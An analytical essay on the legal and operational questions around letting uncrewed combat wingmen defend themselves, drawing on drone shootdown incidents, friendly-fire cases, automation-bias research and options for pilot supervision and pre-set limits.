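President Trump ordered strikes on Iran in response, then called them off. The United States reportedly carried out a cyber operation against Iranian missile control systems instead. Trump wrote that the expected deaths, reportedly 150, were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Schmitt points out that the legal test for proportionality compares the force used with what is needed to stop the attack, not with the damage already done. The president's reasoning was closer to the moral objection about life and equipment.

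Lawyers doubted that the loss of the drone justified strikes at all. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. In a case about Iranian oil platforms, it left open whether mining a single warship might be enough. Schmitt places an attack on a drone, with no lives at risk, well below that level. Deeks and Anderson (2019), in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, also thought the US claim was weaker because no one could have died. They called the issue "a question of first impression", meaning no earlier case had settled it.

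Under the United States' Law of War Manual, the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force, so shooting down a drone in international airspace could trigger that right. Schmitt notes that few countries share this view. Martin (2020), in *On Iranian Gunboats*, warns against mistaking American views of self-defense for the mainstream.

Even on the American view, the strikes were hard to justify as self-defense because the attack on the drone was over. Schmitt thought they would have been unlawful retaliation unless the government had reliable intelligence of further attacks, and a Lawfare commentary raised the same objection. A wingman's interceptor avoids this problem because it stops an attack that is still under way. The incident therefore better supports shooting down an incoming missile than striking back after the drone is lost.

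The dispute over the drone's position offers less support for self-defense by wingmen. Schmitt concludes that the United States had no right of self-defense if the Global Hawk was in Iranian airspace. Opinio Juris' *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019) criticizes Schmitt for applying different law on each side of the border and argues that a single body of law should govern both cases.

If Schmitt is right, a small navigation error could turn a lawful interception into an unlawful one. A pilot who had strayed over the border could still argue that the missile threatened a human life, but if an uncrewed wingman were alone there, the only claim of self-defense would be the state's, which the trespass had defeated. The US standing rules complicate this, because unit commanders "always retain" the right to defend their units, with no exception for trespass.

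The United States has mostly shown restraint when nobody was hurt. Deeks and Anderson note that the Trump administration had not always responded with force when its drones were shot down over Syria and Yemen. The secretary of state had reportedly warned Iran that a single American casualty would bring a military response, but he gave no such warning about equipment. In December 2016 Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone near the survey ship operating it (Schmitt and Goddard 2017). The United States protested, and China returned the drone within days.

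### The collision over the Black Sea, March 2023

On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to US European Command, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller. The drone's operators then had to bring it down in international waters.

Russia's defense ministry denied that the aircraft had touched. It said the drone had entered an area Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine, with its transponder off, and lost control after turning sharply. Two days later the Pentagon published video from the drone that showed a fighter releasing fuel as it passed very close, and then a bent propeller. The video supports the American account of the fuel and the damage, though the camera feed cut out at the moment of the reported collision.

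The United States called the interception reckless and unprofessional, summoned the Russian ambassador and continued its flights, but did not respond with force. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aggressive flying was intentional but that he wasn't yet sure whether the collision was.

That uncertainty would be dangerous if a wingman could shoot. Any simple test based on closest approach would flag a fighter approaching at high speed on a path that passes within a few meters. Software might classify the approach as an attack and kill the pilot, even though American officials with time to study the video couldn't confirm that the collision was deliberate. Under the US standing rules, the fuel dumping might even have counted as a hostile act, since hostile acts include force that directly hinders a mission. But force can be permitted and still be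 unwise, and a pilot at the scene might have recognized the behavior as dangerous harassment rather than an attack.

Outside the United States, the case for shooting would have been even weaker. Martin agreed with Schmitt and a co-author that Iranian gunboats' harassment of American warships in 2020 was neither an armed attack nor an imminent one, so it could not justify force. Those warships had crews, and it would be harder to justify a deadly response to the harassment of an uncrewed drone.

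The question of property arose again when Russian officials said they would try to recover the Reaper's wreckage. The United States had no warships in the Black Sea to stop them. American rules on recovering property at sea might have supported a confrontation, but the Pentagon played down the value of the debris and said it had taken steps to protect sensitive information.

### Do lawyers agree about unit self-defense?

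Neither drone fired at its attacker, so these incidents show how states respond to losing an uncrewed aircraft, but not whether such an aircraft may defend itself. The closest legal concept is unit self-defense, whose basis is disputed. The dispute matters little when a crewed aircraft is attacked, because protecting the crew's lives justifies self-defense under almost any theory, but it could determine whether an uncrewed wingman flying alone may defend itself.

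In *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), Henderson and Cavanagh, two Australian air force lawyers writing in a personal capacity, regard unit self-defense as a term from rules of engagement with no independent legal basis. They break it down into a limited delegation of the state's right of self-defense, a reminder that people may defend themselves and others under criminal law, and an order to use force when certain conditions are met.

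The criminal-law part gives an uncrewed wingman little basis for defending itself when no people are in danger. The delegated right depends on whether an attack on a drone is an armed attack, which is doubtful outside the United States. The order can require a commander to use force, but on this theory it can't create a legal right to do so.

An article published by the Royal Australian Navy cites Dale Stephens's argument that unit self-defense applies independently of the rules of engagement, and proposes removing self-defense from those rules. If a unit has its own right to stop an attack, its commander could more easily claim that the right covers all the unit's aircraft, with or without crews. But the article is about ships whose crews might die while waiting for permission, so its reasoning doesn't automatically apply to an uncrewed wingman.

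In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn, a US Army colonel, criticizes the American rules for basing national, unit and individual self-defense on a single legal foundation. The criticism matters more for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones. If the three rights are one, a commander can defend a drone under a justification that was developed to protect people. If they are separate, someone has to specify which one the commander is exercising.

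Few lawyers have directly addressed whether a drone may defend itself. In the comments under an article Henderson co-wrote, Henderson asked a reader who was writing about self-defense whether his draft discussed using force to defend the drone itself. The reader said it didn't and asked for Henderson's thoughts. He also accepted that a unit under attack may respond, but thought that letting it respond to hostile intent went too far. On that view, a wingman would have to wait until a missile was in the air before responding.

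Governments could write a rule before scholars agree. It could let a wingman destroy missiles to save itself but fire at crewed aircraft only to protect people. Allies would also need to compare their rules. On a peacetime patrol with European fighters, an American wingman might have broader permission to shoot than the European pilots. Cole and colleagues advise partners to tell each other about such differences whenever feasible. For a wingman, that would include telling the other pilots what its software will treat as an attack.

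## Can a pilot supervise a wingman that fires on its own?

A pilot can decide when and where a wingman may fire, but will rarely have time to check each shot. This matters because the US exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles covers only weapons that an operator supervises. A wingman's operator may have only seconds to object while flying a fighter through the same attack and directing several other wingmen.

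The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These must distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for an operator to step in or a maximum number of weapons per operator. A wingman could therefore meet these display and control requirements and still leave its pilot too little time to step in.

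### Three ways to give permission

In the most cautious arrangement, the wingman fires only if the pilot approves the shot. Its software detects and classifies an incoming missile, chooses an interceptor and sends a request to the leader's cockpit. The request shows the missile's track, the time until it arrives and the proposed shot. If the pilot refuses or doesn't answer, the wingman doesn't fire. Because a person selects each target, a wingman that worked only this way would be semi-autonomous under US policy and wouldn't need the exemption.

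Under a veto arrangement, the wingman signals that it is about to fire and starts a countdown. The pilot sees the same track with the countdown and a stop button, and the wingman fires unless the pilot presses the button in time.

The pilot can also give permission by switching on a defensive mode before the wingman enters danger. The pilot sets the mode's limits or accepts those already loaded, and the wingman confirms them. When a missile approaches, the wingman fires at once and the display shows the launch. This arrangement most closely matches the automatic setting on the ALE-47 flare dispenser. For the wingman to count as operator-supervised, the pilot would still need a way to stop it.

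The table applies all three to the earlier example of a missile detected 15 kilometers away, which arrives in 12.5 seconds. It assumes a five-second countdown for the veto.

| What the pilot does | Request | Veto | Advance permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves after five seconds | Interceptor meets the missile at 3.6 km | Same | Interceptor has already launched and meets the missile at 6.0 km |
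| Objects after three seconds | No launch | No launch | Interceptor is in flight, and the pilot can only try to destroy it |
| Is too busy to respond | No launch | Launch after five seconds | Immediate launch |

The veto is a reasonable compromise only if the countdown gives the pilot time to judge the shot. In two seconds, a pilot can press a button but can't work out whether the shot should be stopped. If four wingmen announce shots at the same moment and the pilot needs five seconds to check each one, at least three will fire unchecked. If the wingmen had to request permission instead, the same overload would keep at least three from launching their interceptors in time. An air force choosing between the two must decide whether it would rather risk losing drones or exposing other aircraft to unchecked shots when the pilot is busy.

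### When the link fails

An enemy that jams the data link can cut the pilot out of the decision. A wingman that needs approval then can't use its interceptors, though it can still turn, jam and release flares. A wingman that fires unless the pilot vetoes it will fire when the countdown ends, because the pilot can't object. The software could guard against this by treating silence as agreement only after the cockpit confirms that the warning has reached the display.

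Permission given in advance can remain valid if the link to the pilot is lost, since the wingman already has its instructions. That is its main military advantage, but also a danger, because a pilot who sees a friendly aircraft enter the area can't warn the wingman. One compromise would keep the permission valid for a short time after contact ends. Thirty seconds would cover a brief interruption, but a wingman flying at 250 meters per second would travel 7.5 kilometers in that time. Under the stricter reading of the US directive, it probably wouldn't count as supervised during those 30 seconds.

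Shield AI advertises that its Hivemind software, one of the programs that fly American wingmen, can work without a datalink. Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot at the company, writes in *Beyond the Airframe* that Hivemind carries out a commander's intent where "the datalink goes dark", but doesn't say whether that includes firing.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, would forbid a wingman from firing on its own in most cases. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications fail or degrade, such a weapon could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. The Pentagon's old rule on lost links covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The bill's restriction makes no exception for incoming missiles, and an operator cannot have selected a missile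 launched after the link goes down. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Who answers for a mistake

If a pilot approves a wingman's request to fire and the wingman shoots down a friendly aircraft, the approval shows who made the final decision but not whose error caused the shootdown. The pilot is the obvious person to blame, but may have seen only a symbol that the software had labeled a missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in that position, and US investigators found no negligence.

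The veto gives the weakest basis for blaming the pilot. An inquiry would have to decide whether a pilot who was dodging a missile should also have pressed the veto button within a few seconds. If it excuses the pilot, responsibility passes to whoever set the length of the countdown and the number of wingmen assigned to the pilot.

When permission is given in advance, investigators can ask more useful questions, such as whether the person who switched on the mode knew which friendly aircraft were nearby, whether the commander set sensible limits, and whether anyone had warned them about the software's known errors. People make these decisions over minutes or hours, so they have time to make them well.

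It may be hard to establish who was in charge of a wingman when it fired. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the Air Force will use its uncrewed wingmen. He told a panel in February that potentially dozens of people would interact with one aircraft in a day, according to the transcript in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). If one pilot switches on the defensive mode and hands the wingman to another, the second pilot has to know that the mode is on.

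The Senate bill would require an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the software had contributed. This would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. The rule would prevent a senior officer from leaving all the blame with a pilot, but it could also assign responsibility to a general who knew nothing about the flight.

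### What American tests have done so far

The Air Force has so far described its tests in terms of requests and orders. In 2022, Major General Scott Jobe expected consent to be given through a designation on a screen or a button in a nearby cockpit, "at least early on" (DefenseScoop, 2022). He thought some non-kinetic tools, a term that often covers electronic warfare, might also need approval because mistakes with them could be just as bad. The Pentagon's directive sets looser rules for such tools.

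Officials described a similar practice at an aerospace conference in 2026. Major Trent McMullen's squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida tests autonomous software on two XQ-58 drones. He said the software had to request permission before taking simulated shots. Aerospace America reports that this applied even to programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error.

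The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, an Air Combat Command official, told the same panel that the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, but it contains no such requirement. The request rule is therefore the Air Force's choice, and the service could drop it without breaking the directive.

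Official statements about live firings are stricter still, but leave some room for interpretation. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". Taken literally, this rules out both the veto and advance permission. But the same statement quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". White may mean that the pilot orders a shot and the software performs the steps, but his words could also describe a pilot who sets limits and lets the software choose when to fire.

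The July firing that prompted this statement doesn't settle the matter, because it didn't require a pilot to judge, under attack, whether a wingman had correctly identified a real missile. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A fired at a simulated target beyond line of sight. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert, while D'Urso thought its colored bands indicated a live warhead. The YFQ-42A's shot in November also had no real target and didn't require a pilot to make that judgment.

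In Australia's first air-to-air firing, in December 2025, the Ghost Bat flew with a Super Hornet fighter. Boeing said that permission to shoot came from an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft with a crew of operators. Those operators would supervise a wingman better than a fighter pilot would, as long as their link to it worked, because there are more of them, they have better displays, and they aren't dodging missiles at the same time.

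American pilots have only begun to direct the new wingmen from the air. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both types without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, which carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). In an earlier demonstration, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an older drone, the MQ-20 (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*).

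The companies have disclosed more about how their programs fly the aircraft than about how they would use weapons. Sidekick, the rival program from Collins Aerospace, flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February while following commands from an operator on the ground, according to Military Times (2026). Shield AI's Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A later that month. During that flight, control switched to Anduril's own program, which completed the same test points, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports. These accounts don't explain how any of the programs would request permission to shoot.

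### Can one pilot watch several wingmen?

McMullen's squadron has studied this question most directly. In a simulated fight beyond visual range, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s under autonomous control, mainly to measure the pilots' workload and awareness. The team recommended better ways to show what the software is doing and what it is about to do, but the published account gives no workload figures. Jensen told the February panel that the mental burden of managing other aircraft was "quite high", and expected it to fall as the software improved.

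Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's wingman program, said that pilots learning to use the new display at first wanted to see everything and control every detail. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broad instructions, like plays in a football game. Helfrich took this as a sign of growing trust.

Such trust may be justified for holding formation, which the pilots have seen succeed many times. Those successes are much weaker evidence about rare mistakes in choosing targets, which hundreds of trials may never reveal. A pilot who had stopped watching would also be less likely to notice such a mistake.

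In experiments, people often defer to a machine even when its advice is random. Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), briefly showed participants images in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants had no military training and couldn't look at the images again, so the figures probably overstate the effect on a pilot with good sensors, although a pilot with five seconds to decide would also have little chance to look again.

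Training can help, though a little knowledge of AI may not. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

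An older study compared requests and vetoes directly. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people control one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The participants either did everything themselves, approved the software's proposals, or let it act unless they objected. The software's advice was always right for half of them and right 95 percent of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better when they approved proposals than under either alternative. This result favors requests over vetoes, but the group was small, and the participants did not have to fly a fighter or evade a missile while answering.

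Monitoring aids can also make people worse at noticing problems on their own. In a simulated flight task by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), participants without an aid missed about 3 percent of events, while those with one missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave wrong advice that other instruments contradicted, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time. Most participants were students, but an earlier simulator study by some of the same researchers found that airline pilots made the same kind of mistake, shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

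Even an unreliable supervisor could be worth having. In the earlier invented example, a wingman fires at ten real missiles and two friendly aircraft over 1,000 flights. A pilot who stopped half of the mistaken shots and wrongly blocked a tenth of the good ones would spare one friendly crew and leave one uncrewed wingman exposed to a missile. That is a good trade, but a pilot who approved every shot would add delay and prevent no mistakes.

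### Limits that don't depend on a quick reaction

A pilot can't be relied on to catch every error, so much of the control has to come from limits set before takeoff. The Senate bill would add a designated set of targets to the directive's limits on time and area, and it would stop the software from widening any of these limits without human authorization.

The most important limit is to allow only munitions as targets, but the loss of the Tornado showed that this works only if the software can recognize a munition. Physical thresholds, such as a minimum closing speed, could help. In the earlier examples, the missile closed at 1,200 meters per second and the friendly fighter at 600, so a rule against firing at anything closing at less than 900 would have spared the fighter. But that rule would also stop the wingman from intercepting slower missiles, and it wouldn't protect two friendly supersonic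 jets meeting head-on.

Limiting the area and duration of the wingman's defensive mode reduces mistakes even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose the wingman meets 20 friendly aircraft on each flight, but only two of them while the mode is on. The expected number of mistaken shots over 500 flights falls from 1 to 0.1. If four of the five real missiles also arrive while the mode is on, the air force gives up only one interception. People are also well suited to setting these limits, because doing so depends on knowing the plan and who else is flying.

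A cap on shots limits how often the wingman can repeat a mistake, though it does little to prevent a single one. If a fault made four friendly jets look like missiles, a cap of two would let the wingman fire at no more than two of them. After two shots, the pilot would have to renew the permission, and until then the wingman could use only decoys and jamming against a third missile. The right cap therefore depends on how many missiles the air force expects and how much it values the wingman.

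A separate program could enforce these limits. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes runtime assurance, in which software monitors an autonomous system, keeps it within tested bounds and, if necessary, switches it to a fallback or returns control to a person. For a wingman under attack, the fallback should be to hold fire and use its other defenses. Returning control to a pilot five seconds before impact would satisfy a rule about human control, but the pilot would have no real choice.

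After a bad shot, a record of each decision can prevent another and help establish responsibility. The Senate bill would require records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions. The records should also show what was on the pilot's display and when it appeared. The Lieber Institute lists the difficulty of producing auditable logs among the problems of reviewing autonomous weapons. Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model why a wingman acted as it did. That would be convenient for a debriefing, but a fluent explanation may not match the calculation that led to the shot, so investigators would still need the original data.

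Testing has to cover the pilot as well as the software. To be 95 percent confident that the software misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 passes without an error. Most would have to be simulated, and a simulation can leave out the same situations that the designers overlooked. Testers could use live exercises to concentrate on jammed links, failed transponders and several attacks at once. They could also insert false requests without warning and count how many the pilots approve, much as airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. If pilots approved nearly all of them, the air force would know that its request button provided no supervision.

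## Where does defense become attack?

Defense becomes attack when a wingman shoots at whatever launched or guided a missile rather than at the missile itself. Intercepting a missile stops an attack already under way. Destroying a radar or a fighter may prevent the next attack, but it can kill people, sometimes based only on a guess about what they intend. Pilots and tank crews already have equipment that helps them do both, but in nearly every published case it fires automatically only at the incoming munition, and a person fires any shots at the attackers.

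### Seven responses and five tests

The table lists seven ways a wingman could respond to a threat, from mildest to most aggressive. It compares them by target, trigger, how soon harm would follow, distance to the target, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A radar "locks on" when it stops searching the sky and follows one aircraft.

| Response | Target | Trigger | Harm would follow in | Distance | Can a mistake be undone? |
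|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy the missile | Munition | Launch | Seconds | Close to the aircraft | Mostly; it wastes cartridges |
| Jam its guidance | Munition or radar, without damage | Launch or lock | Seconds | Up to tens of kilometers | Yes, by switching off the jammer |
| Destroy the missile | Munition | Launch | Seconds | A few kilometers | No, if the "missile" was an aircraft |
| Destroy the radar guiding it | Equipment, often with a crew nearby | Launch | Seconds | Tens of kilometers | No |
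| Shoot the aircraft that fired | Usually crewed | Launch | Seconds for this missile, unknown for the next | Tens of kilometers | No |
| Shoot an aircraft that has only locked on | Usually crewed | Inferred intent | Unknown, perhaps never | Tens of kilometers | No |
| Clear a path in advance | Radars and launchers with crews | A plan | Only if the mission goes ahead | Up to hundreds of kilometers | No |

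A mistake is more serious if the target has a crew, and more likely if the threat is inferred. The case for leaving a person out of the decision is stronger when there is little time to respond. A distant target usually leaves more time to decide, but sensors identify it less reliably and the shot may cross a border.

Decoys and jamming do well on every test, and destroying the missile does well on all but the last. Destroying the radar still responds to a launch, but the decision must also account for the people at the radar and its distance from the wingman. If the wingman shoots an aircraft that has only locked on, it is responding to a lock-on instead of a launch, and pilots also lock on to identify another aircraft or to warn it away.

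Destroying air defenses to clear a path fails every test of self-defense. During the 2026 war with Iran, American drones helped destroy Iranian radars and missile launchers, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026). A strike destroyed an early-warning radar near Kashan on the day the United States hit the entrances to the underground enrichment halls at Natanz. In a war, commanders can order such strikes without claiming self-defense. If a wingman's software could treat them as self-defense, almost any attack on an air defense system would count.

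### The HARM missile's self-protect mode

Automatic equipment already handles the mildest defensive responses, which use only decoys and radio signals. The ALQ-213 controller can run an aircraft's jamming pods and its chaff and flare dispenser once the pilot turns a knob, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Upgrade Helps Pilots Focus*.

Automatic help can extend to destroying a radar, because the radar warning receiver that would trigger an aircraft's chaff can also aim a weapon. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar transmissions. Its self-protect mode attacks radars that pose an immediate threat to the aircraft, according to *HARM Missile*, part of a US Navy manual. Kopp (1998), in *Texas Instruments (Raytheon) AGM-88 HARM*, explains that the aircraft's radar warning receiver directs the missile in this mode. The missile gets a ranked list of threats and,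 after launch, attacks the one at the top. It can attack in any direction, including behind the aircraft.

Published accounts disagree about who fires the HARM in its self-protection mode. Parsch (2002), in *Raytheon (Texas Instruments) AGM-88 HARM*, writes that a launch computer decides which target to attack and launches the missile. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Training System Plan for the AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1999) says that "the aircrew" employs the HARM, but doesn't discuss this mode separately. Parsch may mean only that the computer sends the launch signal after the pilot consents. That arrangement is more likely, since reports of HARM shots in self-defense consistently describe a pilot firing.

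The pilot may not choose the radar that a HARM missile hits. Kopp reports that if the intended radar stops transmitting, the missile automatically switches to the next most important one. Such a missile comes close to meeting the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, although a pilot who accepted the whole list of radars might count as having selected each one.

Newer versions also make the distinction between equipment and people less reliable. According to Parsch, the AGM-88E has its own small radar for the final approach and can hit a missile site's control vehicle as well as its radar antenna. The operators are likely to sit in the control vehicle.

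The HARM weighs about 360 kilograms, so the proposed French wingman, with its 500-kilogram payload, could carry only one. But a wingman doesn't have to carry the weapon if it can find the radar for someone else to attack.

### SPECTRA as an aiming aid

SPECTRA can locate a radar and pass its position to the Rafale's weapon system. On an older version of its product page, Thales said this data could be used for targeting in the "defence suppression role", which means attacking air defenses. On the current page, Thales says the data can be used to target threats when "the defensive mission requires their neutralization". The function appears to be the same, but Thales now describes it as defensive.

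Neither page specifies who decides to fire. Presumably the pilot does, because the tracks appear in the cockpit and no published account suggests that SPECTRA can launch a missile.

In July 2026, Dassault and the French company Harmattan AI announced a test in which a drone carrying a sensor called Namib located a radar several dozen kilometers away and sent its position to a Rafale, which simulated a strike, Janes reported. The companies had begun developing Namib only that January, according to Joint Forces News' *Dassault and Harmattan NAMIB Payload Engagement*. The announcement describes the Rafale as controlling the drone, so this was a crewed attack with an uncrewed scout. Giving the drone a missile and permission to use it would be a small engineering change, but it would transfer the decision to fire from the Rafale's crew to the drone's software.

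### Trophy, which stops the round and finds the shooter

The division of labor between machine and crew is clearest on tanks. Trophy, an Israeli defense system made by Rafael, uses radars around the vehicle to detect rockets and missiles. No person could approve a shot at them in time, so the computer fires by itself. Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS* (2018) explains that it fires a small burst of metal projectiles, and only at a round it predicts will hit the vehicle.

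To intercept a round, Trophy has to measure the round's path, which also reveals the launcher's location. *Trophy Active Protection System*, from the American supplier Leonardo DRS, says the system immediately reports the shooter's location to the crew, a command network or both. It can also turn the main gun, a sensor or a smaller weapon toward that location while still countering the incoming round. A company official quoted in *DRS and Rafael Propose New Tank Active Protection System to Army* (2014) called this "slew-to-cue".

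The crew then decides whether to fire the gun. The system has aimed it but cannot determine whether a soldier, a child or nobody is standing where the rocket came from. Trophy is therefore a precedent for automatic interception combined with human return fire, but not for a wingman that shoots back without human approval.

### The F-16 that fired at an American radar

On March 24, 2003, the pilot of a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar of an American Patriot battery.

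Nobody was hurt, partly because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). Television reporter Robert Riggs, who was with the soldiers, recalled in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that everything went white and they thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

The Patriot's radar had locked on to the aircraft, so the warning equipment had worked. The mistake was to infer that the radar belonged to an enemy. The Defense Science Board said the target was "believed to be an enemy" missile system. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said that the pilot may not have known it was a Patriot and "did the right thing". Coyle also expected investigators to look at Patriot's automated mode, in which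 the radar may lock on without an operator.

If that happened when the F-16 fired on the Patriot battery, a machine created the threat and a person responded with force. *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (Fox News) reports that US Central Command initially found no one at fault and said everyone had acted "according to their training". A day earlier, a Patriot crew had shot down the British Tornado in what *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* calls perceived self-defense. In the two incidents, a Patriot crew and an F-16 pilot each fired on their own side, believing they were defending themselves.

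Other pilots responded less drastically when Patriot radars locked on to them. They dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's account of the incident. They took a risk by holding fire, since Patriots did shoot down two friendly jets. But a pilot can't recall a HARM after firing it, and the strike might have killed soldiers if the battery's crew had been closer to the radar.

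One F-16 pilot was unapologetic, saying the Patriots now had one fewer radar to target him with. This is an argument for attacking because of a radar lock alone, and it would justify destroying any radar that might be dangerous, whoever owned it.

### How far pilots have stretched self-defense

Long before 2003, American pilots over Iraq had permission to fire on a radar that locked on to them. The United States, Britain and, at first, France were enforcing no-fly zones for Iraqi aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that US policy let pilots retaliate immediately if they felt threatened, whether Iraq had fired or only used a tracking radar. In the incident it covered, the pilot was inside the northern zone and fired at a radar 11 miles outside it.

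A radar lock can be hard to verify even afterward. On November 2 and 4, 1996, two F-16 pilots fired HARMs after their instruments indicated that Iraqi radars were tracking them. The day after the first shot, the Pentagon said that analysis had not confirmed any radar activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Didn’t Target Pilot Who Fired Missile in Iraq*. Kozaryn (1996), in *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*, reported that officials nevertheless thought both pilots had acted appropriately. By the end of that week the Pentagon had reversed itself and concluded that both locks were real, based on flight data, interviews with the pilots and separate intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Pilots Were Right to Fire*. Software on an uncrewed wingman would have to determine whether a lock was real in seconds, using only its own sensors and data-link information.

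In January 1999, two F-15s fired four missiles at Iraqi MiG-25s that had illuminated them with radar, Lopez reported. Three of the four were AIM-120s, the type that American uncrewed wingmen have since fired in tests. F-14s fired two more missiles in a separate incident that day, and all six missed. Two days later, an F-16 fired at a missile site that had targeted it with radar but had not launched anything. The White House called this "legitimate self-defense", according to RFE/RL (1999).

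On January 12 an F-16 attacked an early-warning radar, which searches for aircraft but doesn't guide missiles to them. DVIDS's *U.S. Firm Against Increased Iraqi No-Fly Violations* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who justified the shot by comparing Iraq's linked air defenses to a string of firecrackers: "You only light one fuse". On this reasoning, any of the network's more than 100 early-warning radars was a fair target at any time, which brought self-defense very close to attacking air defenses to clear a path through them.

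People made all these decisions, under political control and with public explanations afterward. The decisions show that armed forces have accepted broad self-defense by pilots, but they don't show the same for machines. They also show how each shot can make the next one easier to justify, which is a reason to define a wingman's limits with a list of targets instead of the word "defense".

### A lock, a launch and a second aircraft

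Suppose two neighboring countries are at peace but on bad terms. A crewed fighter and its wingman are patrolling 10 kilometers inside their own border. A foreign fighter, 40 kilometers away on its own side, locks its radar on to the crewed fighter. Twenty seconds later it launches a missile that averages 1,000 meters per second and will arrive in 40 seconds. Ten seconds after the launch, a second foreign fighter, 30 kilometers away, turns toward the patrol. The distances ignore the aircraft's movement during a missile's flight.

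The patrol's air force could have given the wingman one of three exceptions to the rule that a person must approve each use of force:

- A narrow exception covers maneuver, decoys, jamming and interception of a missile.
- A middle exception also covers an attack on whatever is guiding a missile already in flight, even if it has a crew.
- A broad exception also covers anything that has fired or shows hostile intent.

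| Moment | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock (0 seconds) | Turn away, jam and warn the pilot | Same as narrow | Shoot the fighter that locked on |
| Launch (20 seconds) | Release decoys and intercept the missile | Also shoot the fighter while it guides the missile | Shoot the fighter whether or not it is still guiding |
| Second fighter turns in (30 seconds) | Track it and warn the pilot | Same as narrow | Shoot the second fighter |

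After the lock, the pilot has time to decide whether to fire, but the broad exception leaves that decision to the wingman. If the wingman fires at the lock, a missile the foreign pilot launches 20 seconds later is a response to an attack, and the other country can claim self-defense with good reason.

The launch justifies a stronger response, although some doubt remains about the missile's target. In Air & Space Magazine's *Above & Beyond*, a pilot who flew over Iraq recalls that after a launch, crews told each other whether their warning receivers showed a radar tracking them. A clear receiver was reassuring, but it could be faulty. A narrow exception is suited to this doubt because an interceptor fired at a missile meant for someone else does little harm. Using the earlier figures, a missile detected at 15 kilometers would be intercepted 6 kilometers from the wingman, over the wingman's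 own country. By contrast, a missile fired at the foreign fighter would have to fly 30 kilometers past the border.

That shot might also come too late. It can stop the incoming missile only if it arrives while the missile still needs guidance. If D is the distance to the launching aircraft, w the speed of the wingman's missile, d the delay before it fires and G the time for which the incoming missile needs guidance, then:

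D/w + d < G

If the incoming missile switches on its own radar for the last 15 kilometers, it needs outside guidance for the first 25 seconds. A wingman's missile that also averages 1,000 meters per second would take 40 seconds to reach the fighter. Even if the wingman fired at once, its missile would need to average more than 1,600 meters per second to arrive before the outside guidance ends.

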